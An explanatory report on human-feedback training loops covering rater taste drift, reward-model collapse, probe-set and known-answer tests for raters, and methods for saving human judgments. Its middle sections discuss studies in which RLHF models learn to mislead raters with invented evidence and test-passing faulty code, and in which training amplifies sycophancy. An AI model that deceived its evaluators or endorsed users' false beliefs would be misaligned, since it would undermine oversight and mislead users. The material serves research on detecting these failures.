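These models assume a speed of change rather than measuring it. Since Jack Brehm's experiments in the 1950s, psychologists have tried to measure one possible source of change, the act of choosing. In the classic design, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall.

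For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences, but the design produces the same pattern when preferences stay fixed. Suppose someone's true liking is 6.5 for one song and 5.5 for another, but their first ratings are imprecise and they give both a 6. Asked to choose, they will probably take the song they really like more. On the second rating, the two songs will on average score 6.5 and 5.5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1 although the person's taste hasn't changed, because the choice reflected a preference that didn't show up in the first ratings.

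Researchers can correct for this with a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. If the ratings of the chosen and rejected items move apart in that group, the choice can't be the cause, because it comes after both ratings. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the artifact in some way, with 2,191 participants in total. They still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that publication bias explained it.

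An experiment by Johansson (2013) avoids the artifact. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the researchers presented the rejected face as the one the person had chosen. When the same pairs came up again, people picked the initially rejected faces more often, and they rated those faces as more attractive when judging them individually. A pre-existing preference would have favoured the faces they had originally chosen.

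However, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered experiment with real payoffs, found no such effect in decisions about risk, so the effect may depend on what people are choosing. The effect also applies to particular items that were close to a tie, and a rater seldom sees the same two answers again. For it to cause drift in a training loop, choosing an answer would have to make raters like other answers in the same style more. That is plausible, but these experiments don't show it.

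Auditors can mistake a rater's slips for a change in standards. Suppose a developer picks out the pairs on which a rater first chose the warm answer and shows them again later. Some of those first choices were slips, so the rater will pick the warm answer less often the second time, and this can look like a loss of interest in warmth. The developer can avoid this by choosing the test pairs before the rater first judges them.

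### Exposure over an evening and over eight weeks

The best experiments on exposure to algorithms concern political opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose further videos from sets of four recommendations. These sets were either evenly split between the two sides or had three videos that took the same side as the one just watched. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

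The recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, which the platform's records would have shown, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Liu and colleagues stress that sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and that they can't rule out effects of long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied the effect of duration by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by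 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change people's minds without their noticing. But raters see the model's style in every answer, while an economic policy may come up only now and then in ordinary use. People also tend to hold political views more firmly than views on whether a reply should open with sympathy. Raters' taste in style could well drift by more than one point.

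Effects also seem to depend on what kind of content changes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a field experiment in which researchers altered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X and found an effect on political hostility. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested that changing a feed's ideological balance often does little, while changing its amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also cautioned that the experiment ran during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects. Tone may therefore influence people more easily than arguments do, and raters compare chatbot answers largely on tone.

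Together, the experiments make it unlikely that raters' tastes change quickly, but they don't rule out a small drift. Even when tastes stay fixed, as in the flattery example, the effect of a slight preference compounds over many rounds. If tastes also shift toward the model's outputs, the preference itself can grow.

### When taste and the model change together

Wei and colleagues combine both processes in one model. Each answer x has a list of features φ(x), such as how warm or how technical it is, and raters have a matching list of weights, w, that describes their current taste. An answer's value to them is the product w·φ(x). In each round, people choose by the Luce rule and the developer retrains the model on a mixture of chosen answers and reference data:

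$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Here η is the share of chosen answers in the mixture, and H is the factor from the fixed-preference calculation, K times an answer's average chance of winning. Taste then moves towards the new model's average output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The number β sets how fast raters' tastes drift. If it is 0, their tastes never change, and if it is 1, they immediately want whatever the model now produces on average. These raters drift towards the model's output whether or not they like it, unlike the people in Dean and Morgenstern's model, who move away from things they dislike.

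Suppose every answer is either warm or practical, and raters value warm answers at 0.6 and practical ones at 0.4. With this gap of 0.2, warm answers win 55% of mixed pairs, as flattering ones did earlier. Raters see two answers at a time, there is no reference data, and β is either 0 or 0.1.

| Warm share at the start | After 20 rounds, fixed taste | After 20 rounds, drifting taste | How often raters then pick the warm answer, drifting taste |
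|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 96% | 64% |
| 30% | 76% | 11% | 39% |

Drift strengthens the raters' existing preference when the model starts even, but reverses it when the model starts at 30%. In the second case, the model produces mostly practical answers at first, raters get used to them, and by the fifth round they slightly prefer them. Their choices then push the model further toward practical answers. The same raters, starting with the same taste, end up with opposite models purely because of what the first model produced.

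Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. Without reference data, any answer can end up as the only one the model produces, with raters' taste matching it exactly. Their proof that an early leader wins doesn't cover every early lead. For two styles with no features in common, it requires the leader to already make up more than seven-eighths of the model's output and raters' taste to be close to the leader. A smaller lead can be enough, as in the table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

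### What reference data does to a drifting loop

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop has a single stable outcome, which it reaches from any starting model and any initial taste. In the warm and practical example, suppose the reference data are half warm and half practical and make up 10% of each round's training data. This is enough to prevent total collapse, but the outcome still depends on the starting model. With fixed taste, the warm share would settle at 69%. With drifting taste, it settles at 87% if the model starts at 50%, and at 13% if the model starts at 30%.

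Once reference data exceed 20% of the mixture, the warm share ends up at 50% from either start. Raters' initial preference for warmth disappears because their taste follows the model back to an even split. This is a strange result if the aim is to give people what they want, since in this model whoever selects the reference data decides the final outcome, including what raters end up liking.

The proof itself requires far more reference data than the example does. Its condition is

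$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where τ is the sharpness of people's choices. At a sharpness of 1, as in the example, more than 99.7% of the training data must be reference data. Even if people choose almost at random, the figure is more than five-sixths. At the sharpness of 5 that Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, chosen answers could make up only about one part in ten billion. They acknowledge that these are worst-case figures and that more chosen data should be safe in practice. The case for a single outcome at realistic mixtures therefore rests on their experiments.

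### What the experiments tested

The main experiments used an image generator trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, a simulated rater selected 5,000 by the Luce rule, and the researchers retrained the generator on 5,000 images. When the rater initially favoured only planes and the training data contained no real photographs, planes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the rater initially favoured cats, cats came to dominate the output.

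With 90% real photographs in each round, both runs stayed close to an even mix of classes. With 50%, planes levelled off at about half of the output. A different kind of image generator reached roughly 59% planes after ten rounds in each of three repeat runs. GPT-2, an early language model, also collapsed when the researchers retrained it on news stories chosen by a simulated sports fan, and sports made up more than 90% of its output by round ten. Its behaviour matched the theory less closely, because its output was uneven even when it trained only on an even mix of real stories.

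These runs are weaker evidence about drift than they may appear. The researchers set β to 0.01, so more than 80% of the simulated rater's original taste remained after 20 rounds. Most of the collapse would have happened even with fixed preferences, and in an appendix the researchers attribute the differences between their mixtures to the amount of reference data, not to changes in taste. When they raised β to 0.3, the collapse was slower because the varied output of the early rounds weakened the rater's preference for planes before planes began to dominate. A milder version of this occurs in the warm and practical example, where the preference for warmth dips from 55% to 54% before it climbs.

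Wei and colleagues also worked out how to choose reference data cheaply. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of these cost 25 to 30 times as much as pictures of planes or cars. Their method filled one-third of each round's training data with reference images, almost all from those four classes. After 20 rounds, each of the four made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output. An even mix of all ten classes cost 7% less when it filled half of the training data, but left all four below 8%. Filling 80% with the even mix kept all four at or above 8%, at about one and a half times the cost.

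The method worked less well on text. It aimed to keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output and reached 14%, but only with reference data making up 90% of the training mixture. The same amount of evenly mixed reference data reached 12%. A developer could still use the basic idea, which is to devote limited reference data to the kinds of answer that raters' choices are making rarer.

The largest gap is the lack of evidence about how raters actually drift. Wei and colleagues chose the speed of drift rather than estimating it from raters' behaviour, and they cite no study that follows the same raters through successive rounds of training. Such a study would measure β directly by testing each rater on the same kinds of pairs before, during and after months of work on one model. Until someone does this, their model can be used to work out the effects of drift, but not to predict how much drift there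 will be.

### A probe-set test

A developer can look for drift with a probe set, a fixed collection of answer pairs never used in training. In a test of warmth, each pair would contain a warm and a plain version of the same answer, with the same facts and about the same length. The developer mixes these pairs into ordinary work so that raters don't treat them differently. Other pairs should differ in accuracy instead, to show whether a rater's preferences have changed in general or only for warmth.

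Suppose experienced raters pick the warm version in 60% of 1,000 judgments, and new raters pick it in 51% of another 1,000. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{1000}+\frac{0.51\times0.49}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The gap of nine percentage points is therefore about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce if all 2,000 judgments were independent.

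The judgments probably aren't independent, because each rater makes many of them and some raters like warm answers more than others. The next table assumes that the rate of choosing warm answers has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points across raters, which gives a correlation of 0.05 between two judgments by the same rater.

| Raters in each group | Judgments per rater | Size of the gap in standard errors |
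|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.7 |

With only ten raters in each group, the same nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. A developer with a fixed budget learns more by asking many people for a few judgments each.

Carelessness among the new raters could also explain the change, since random errors pull any preference towards 50%. But to turn a 60% preference into 51%, they would have to reverse 45% of their choices, which is almost the same as clicking at random. If they agree with themselves on 80% of repeated pairs, their error rate is probably closer to 11%, which would lower 60% only to about 58%. Tiredness can also shift choices temporarily, so both groups should judge the probe pairs at the same point in a session.

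### Why veterans and newcomers are a poor comparison

Even a statistically significant gap between the two groups doesn't show that the model changed raters' taste. The company may have recruited the groups in different countries or trained them with different guidelines. People who dislike the model's style may also leave sooner.

Departures alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose half of all recruits pick the warm answer 70% of the time and the other half pick it 32% of the time, for an average of 51%. If 80% of the first half stay in the job but only 30% of the second half do, those who remain will pick the warm answer about 60% of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind. This difference in departure rates is extreme, but a smaller one could still account for part of a gap.

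Testing every rater on their first day helps distinguish a change in the rater pool from a change in individual raters' choices. If the veterans already picked warm answers 60% of the time when they joined, the pool has changed rather than their tastes. If the same people have moved from 51% to 60%, their choices have changed, possibly because of practice, new guidelines, wider changes in public taste or exposure to the model. To keep raters' memory of the first test from affecting the second, the developer can split the probe set in half and randomly choose which half each rater sees first.

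Comparing groups at a single moment can even give the wrong direction for an effect. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, variety in consumption fell over time in every group, yet users who relied more on recommendations could end up with more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. Someone who saw only the final figures might conclude that recommendations broaden people's habits.

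### Assigning exposure at random

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of exposure to the current model's answers is to assign raters to it at random. A developer could recruit 200 people and have half of them compare answers from the current model for six weeks, while the other half compare answers from a varied set of other models and human writers. Both groups would have the same guidelines, pay and hours. At the end, everyone would judge the same probe pairs.

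The lottery makes the groups' initial tastes alike on average, and both groups get six weeks of practice. If the group that read the current model's answers picks that model's style more often than the other group does, exposure to the model is the likely cause. If it picks that style less often, boredom with the style is more likely. If both groups' choices have shifted by the same amount since their first day, the cause is something they share, such as practice or the guidelines. A third group, assigned by the same lottery but starting six weeks later, would help separate the effect of practice from changes in the wider world.

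People will still drop out, and those who dislike the current model may leave the first group more often. The developer should therefore pay everyone who started, including those who quit, to complete the final test, and count each person's results in the group they were assigned to by lottery.

With 100 raters in each group and 20 probe judgments per rater, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, using the same correlation as before. A comparison this size would usually detect a five-point shift but would usually miss a one-point shift, like the effect of covert persuasion in the eight-week study. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 2,000 raters in each group. Comparing each rater's final answers with their first-day answers could reduce that number if individual tastes are otherwise stable.

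A company that already collects comparisons for several models could run a version of this experiment at little extra cost. It would only need to assign raters to models at random, keep each rater on the same model for several weeks, and add a few probe pairs at the beginning and end.

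## Testing whether raters can still tell better candidates from worse

Raters can become less useful as training goes on even if their tastes stay the same, because later candidates tend to be more alike, which leaves raters less to choose between. Training also makes whatever wins approval more common, including mistakes that raters fail to notice.

### Candidates that grow alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, studied a loop in which a model judged its own answers and DPO trained it on the best and worst of them. Over four rounds, the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. The loop involved no human raters, but we can calculate how the same narrowing would affect them. If the better answer leads by 1 on the Luce scale, it wins 73% of the time, and it takes about 15 choices to put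 that result two standard errors from an even split. At a ninth of that lead, it wins less than 53% of the time, and reaching two standard errors takes about 1,300 choices.

A bias that all raters share also matters more as the real differences between candidates shrink. If the better answer is shorter, and every rater adds 0.2 to the longer answer's score, the better answer wins 69% of the time with the original lead. With a ninth of that lead and the same bias, it wins only 48% of the time.

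Wang, Wang and colleagues addressed this by taking rejected answers from the original model when these scored lower than the current model's worst, and some of the chosen answers from a temporary, further-trained model. Their version of Llama 3.1-8B then won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, versus 19.7% after ordinary self-rewarding training. Human raters would also find old answers easier to reject, but those choices provide little information about which of two current answers is better.

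Some good answers may disappear from the candidates. A model that gives the right answer 10% of the time includes it in 34% of four-candidate sets, but a model that gives it 1% of the time includes it in only 4%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO gives a model no signal to move towards a good answer that is missing from the compared pairs, however skilled the raters are.

Researchers disagree about how much of this sameness comes from preference training. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten equivalent answers on 1.0% of questions, and the aligned version did so on 28.5%. The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. In another model family, the figure was 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after DPO, and in a third it was only 0.5% at the end of training.

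Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found instead that answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after training on examples, and that preference training made them only modestly more similar. They also added an example to one model's training data that compared time to a sandwich. The model still wrote that time is a river in 48% of its metaphors, and it did not use the sandwich metaphor until the example appeared several times in the data. The two papers measure different things, since Liu counts questions whose answers show no variety at all and Fortier and colleagues measure the average similarity in meaning between answers. A developer can avoid the dispute by measuring how similar the candidates are in each round.

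Using an AI judge to decide close comparisons may not help. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings significantly less well when people considered two answers similar in quality.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve variety directly in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. In ordinary loops with automated judges, the mix of qualities in the answers, such as clarity or vividness, moved further from the original human preferences each round. Their method assigned each request a set of desired qualities, keeping the overall proportions the same as in the human data. Generating both candidates from the same instructions made them too alike to judge well, so the researchers used different instructions for each.

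### Wrong answers that win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still judge a model's answers after RLHF. The models answered questions about long stories in one task and wrote short programs in the other. They were small models from 2023, with about 7 billion parameters.

The researchers hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 computing students to judge the programs. The story raters had the text in front of them and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs on tests they wrote themselves. No rater knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice. The researchers checked the raters' judgments on 250 questions per task against known correct answers.

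| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

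The models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either. People used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. After RLHF, the story answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer obvious contradictions. The faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

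In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained the story models. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check the argument against it.

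Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing-text faults, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two setups. The programming setup also cut off about a third of its programming problems, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

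*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies also cut long texts and that real raters rarely have time to check a long article. This fairly describes some rating work, but it narrows the original claim. The story experiment shows what can happen when training rewards arguments the judge cannot check, but it is weak evidence about RLHF with adequate information. The human results still matter because people who had the whole story approved most of the wrong answers.

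### When agreement wins

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, is a common example of an error that people may approve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it more frequent. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. With r as the reward model's score and β as the RLHF penalty used earlier, the change in the chance of agreement is

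$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The covariance and the average are both over the original model's answers to the same request. If agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and sycophancy rises. Under light training, with a large β, the condition is that agreeing answers have the higher average score.

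Stronger training gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse which kind of answer becomes more common. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 0.2, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 1. Corrections have the higher average score, and with β at 1 the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 47%. With stronger training, at a β of 0.1, the share rises to 99% because of the few agreeing answers that score 1. A developer who tests a reward model only on typical answers would miss this reversal.

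Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to raters' choices between an agreeing and a correcting answer. Which answer scores higher on average depends on the average log-odds across such pairs, not on how often raters choose the agreeing answer overall. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative, so a reward model that fits these choices perfectly would score the correcting answer higher on average.

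To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took many questions in which the user suggested something false and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and picked the one with the highest score. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy therefore depends on the bias in the comparisons.

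Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the request also chooses the answer, as ordinary chatbot users do. They haven't tested this, but a developer could by giving the same pairs of answers to the original user and to someone else.

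Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above the original model's level. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 too high, for example, the penalty is 0.2. Applying it requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and agreement is hard to detect when an answer only implies it. The researchers did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

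### Alignment collapse

Both problems could in theory be temporary, because developers can retrain the reward model on new choices. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can also make things worse. In their account, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Developers then train the next reward model on feedback about those answers, and that feedback can reinforce the errors that made them score well. The researchers call the resulting decline alignment collapse.

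Standard training allows this because each update treats the reward model as fixed, without accounting for how current answers will change later scores. Gauthier and colleagues show that a language model trained to maximise its reward after the reward model has been updated would avoid answers whose high scores are likely to fall once people have judged them, and favour answers whose scores are likely to rise.

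The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an estimate of that future change to the current score. The simplest practical version bases the estimate on the difference between the two latest reward models. An answer that scores 3.0 now but scored 3.4 under the previous reward model may still be overrated. If the change gets a weight of 1, the answer's adjusted score is 2.6. Another answer that rose from 2.7 to 2.8 gets 2.9 and now ranks higher. For choices between pairs, the method uses the change in the gap between the two scores.

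The researchers first tested the idea in a simulation where they knew the ideal output. Standard training moved towards that output at first and then drifted away, while the foresighted version reached it. They found that collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and that a larger reward model could substantially improve standard training.

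They also ran 500 rounds with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and had a different model compare the results on 817 factual questions. Leaving out ties, a version of the remedy that consulted the source of the preference labels while selecting answers won 63.2% of comparisons against standard training. The practical version, which used only the two latest reward models, won 54.6%. It tied on 374 questions, and counting each tie as half a win lowers its result to 52.5%.

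An AI model supplied all the preferences in that experiment, and only the reward model's final layer was trainable. Such a limited reward model should be unusually prone to collapse. The results make the mechanism credible but don't show how often it affects loops with human raters and large reward models.

### Which answers people compare

Developers also influence later rounds through the answers they show raters. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that in effect ranks an answer by its average win rate against the other answers in the data. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60%, and B beats C 90%. B ranks first when all three are equally common, because it beats C so often, but A ranks first if C makes up less than about one-seventh of the answers. The ranking can therefore change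 as training removes poor answers, even if every rater's preferences stay the same. This can't happen if people choose exactly by the Luce rule.

When raters' preferences form a consistent ranking, comparing mostly high-ranked answers tends to widen the gaps the model learns between them. This makes good answers easier to distinguish during training but reduces variety.

As in the flattery example, a preference keeps compounding if training penalises departures from the latest model instead of the original one. Chen and colleagues also consider penalising departures from a blend of the two. Suppose a preference adds 0.2 to the preferred answer's log-odds each round, starting from an even split. That answer's share settles at 60% if the blend keeps half of the latest model's log-odds, and at 88% if it keeps nine-tenths.

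Preferences that go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, can make the model swing between answers without settling. Chen and colleagues found this in simulations based on human quality scores from a public dataset. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or coherence, so the simulations don't show how often real raters' preferences go in circles. They recommend making smaller updates, keeping the reference model closer to a fixed model, and including some answers from outside the current model in the comparisons.

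### Reasons to expect raters to keep up

Human choice need not fail as models improve. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, as the amateurs in Takagi's lighting test showed, so raters don't have to match the model's ability in every respect. Chen and colleagues also cite several studies in which iterative training on newly collected preferences worked better than training once on a fixed dataset.

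New choices can correct a reward model when raters notice its mistakes. For example, a reward model may overrate answers full of invented statistics. Raters who can tell that the statistics are invented will prefer other answers, but raters who are fooled will repeat the model's error.

People can judge answers much better with more time and information. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' story task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge the questions well under those conditions. When the researchers trained models directly on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues' result is also encouraging, because their reward model was trained on ordinary chatbot preferences and still raised accuracy once it received the whole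 story.

However, expert raters and checkable tasks protect against rating errors less reliably than one might expect. The students in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced programmers and could run the code, yet they approved nearly half of the faulty programs the model wrote after RLHF. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark used about 34. A task is checkable only if raters have the time and tools to check it.

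### Pairs with a known correct answer

A developer can check whether raters still recognize the better answer by mixing test pairs into their ordinary work, each with one answer known to be right and one that contains a significant error. A full set of software tests, a calculation, or several experts working without a time limit can establish which answer is right. Agreement among ordinary raters isn't enough to establish this, since they may share a bias.

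The two answers in each test pair should match in length, format, tone and how certain they sound. Otherwise a rater who always picks the longer or more confident answer could do well without noticing the error. The test pairs should look like the other pairs raters see, and each rater should see a question only once.

The test needs two sets of answer pairs. A fixed set, written before the first round, shows whether the raters' skill has changed. A new set, built each round from the current model's answers, shows whether the model's errors have become harder to spot. After each choice, raters also state how likely they think their choice is to be correct, from 50% to 100%. The figures below are invented and assume 500 judgments of each set per round.

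| Round | Accuracy on fixed pairs | Accuracy on new pairs | Average confidence on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% | 78% |
| 10 | 79% | 64% | 80% |

Raters' accuracy on new pairs has fallen by 16 points, more than five standard errors if the judgments are independent. They judge the old pairs as well as ever, so fatigue or a decline in skill is unlikely to explain the drop. If accuracy had dropped on both sets, the developer would look first at the raters and their working conditions. The raters' confidence has not fallen, so they haven't noticed that they are making more mistakes.

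The new pairs can also become harder because the model now makes mistakes only on difficult questions. Wen and colleagues addressed this by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A developer can do the same with the first model and the current one.

Matching removes some of the features that may make the current model's errors convincing, so a second group of new pairs should keep the model's original wording. If raters choose correctly in 78% of matched pairs but only 62% of unmatched ones, they can recognise the error but are letting style outweigh it, and clearer guidelines might help. If they do badly on both groups, they probably need more time, better tools or more expertise.

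Payment can distort the confidence figures. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, $1 for an incorrect one, and $2 for answering "unsure". A rater who had no idea would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 more than by answering "unsure". The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities. A fairer scheme would reduce the payment by the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so that a rater who is 70% sure earns most on average by saying 70%.

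To test for sycophancy, the developer can show the same two answers after different versions of a question, as *EvalSafetyGap* recommends. In one version the user believes the correct answer, in another the user believes the wrong one, and in a third the user gives no opinion. Different raters see each version. If raters choose correctly 85% of the time when the user is right and 62% when the user is wrong, the earlier calculation for order effects separates the two influences:

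$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1.73 + 0.49}{2} = 1.11, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1.73 - 0.49}{2} = 0.62$$

Agreement has a substantial influence here, but correctness still outweighs it, so a reward model that learned these preferences would favour correcting the user. It would favour agreement if the second figure rose above the first. The developer should calculate this separately for each subject, since agreement could already outweigh correctness in some subjects even when the average is good.

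Many requests, including much of what a grieving user might ask, have no single correct answer. A reply may still contain a checkable claim, such as how soon a death must be registered. Known-answer pairs can test whether raters notice a mistake in such a claim, but not whether they can recognise the most comforting reply.

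## Reducing the number of choices people must make

Repeats, probe pairs and known-answer pairs all take up raters' time, and they mostly test the raters instead of improving the model. A developer who wants to do both has to get more out of each human choice. IEC researchers have long worked on this problem, because a search stops when its only judge gets tired. Most of their methods replace some of the person's judgments with guesses, and different kinds of guesses lead to different errors.

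### Predicting a user's scores

A score predictor learns from the designs a user has already judged and estimates how the user would judge others. The program can then breed far more designs than a person could look at and show the user only those with the best predicted scores. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, simulated a program that scored 200 designs in each generation and displayed 20.

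IEC searches are usually so short that they may end before the predictor has learned enough to help. Henmi and colleagues therefore began with predictors trained on ten earlier users. In each generation, the program used the predictor that best matched the current user's scores. In simulation, this sped up the search if the earlier users' tastes were close enough to the current user's.

To test whether real people are that similar, the researchers had groups of 10 or 11 people score the same 15 designs on a five-point scale. Two people's scores typically differed by about 1.1 points for tiny machine parts, 1.5 for lighting and 1.8 or 1.9 for logos. According to the simulations, borrowed predictors should help with the machine parts and the lighting, but not with the logos, because people's tastes in them vary too much. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices also relies on people judging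 alike, so it may be a better substitute for raters on technical questions than on questions of style.

Some programs display the predicted scores so the user only has to correct the wrong ones. This saves typing, but it could bias the user toward the predicted scores.

### Making one choice count for many candidates

Quiroz and colleagues reduce the number of judgments users must make without using a learned predictor. Their program keeps 100 designs and shows the user nine, from which the user picks the best. It then scores every other design by how closely its genes match those of the chosen design. In their simulation, where the goal was a string of 100 ones, 20 picks worked as well as an ordinary search with 200 judgments.

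That tenfold saving is in the number of decisions. A person would still have to look at nine designs for each pick, or 180 in total, so the saving in effort could be much smaller. Scoring by similarity also introduces error. A pick with 60 ones differs from a perfect string in 40 places, so the program scores the perfect string well below a near-copy of the pick.

The program can also breed several generations from one pick. When a simulated user picked from nine random designs every tenth generation, the best string on display after 20 picks had 78.7 ones on average, compared with 65.9 when the user picked every generation. However, picking less often means that each mistake affects ten generations instead of one. When the researchers added random errors to the user's judgments that were as large as the natural spread among random strings, the averages fell to 61.8 and 61.5, so picking less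 often no longer helped.

Showing only the highest-scoring designs made the search more sensitive to the user's mistakes. When the user made small errors and picked a design every tenth generation, the average fell by 5.7 ones if the program showed its top nine designs, but by only 2.5 if it showed a random nine. Quiroz and colleagues explain that a varied set gives the user a chance to correct an earlier mistake. For the same reason, a developer should let raters see some answers that the reward model scored poorly.

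Llorà and colleagues (2005), as summarised by Quiroz and colleagues, built a full ranking from a few choices. Suppose design A beats B, C beats D, and A then beats C. The program can infer that A also beats D. It can fill in the rest by counting how many designs each one beats or loses to, directly or through such a chain. B has one loss and D has two, so B ranks above D although nobody compared them. If A had first been compared with D instead of B, D could have ranked above B. The program trains a predictor on the completed ranking and uses it to score new designs.

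Ranking designs through a knockout contest takes 7 choices for 8 designs and 99 for 100, so the method suits small populations. The University of Illinois notice for this invention describes its purpose as reducing evaluations but gives no measured saving. In a related test with people, Watanabe and colleagues used knockout contests to fit hearing aids. Quiroz and colleagues report that users needed about as many generations as with ordinary scoring but found pairs easier to compare.

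### Narrowing the search or sharing it

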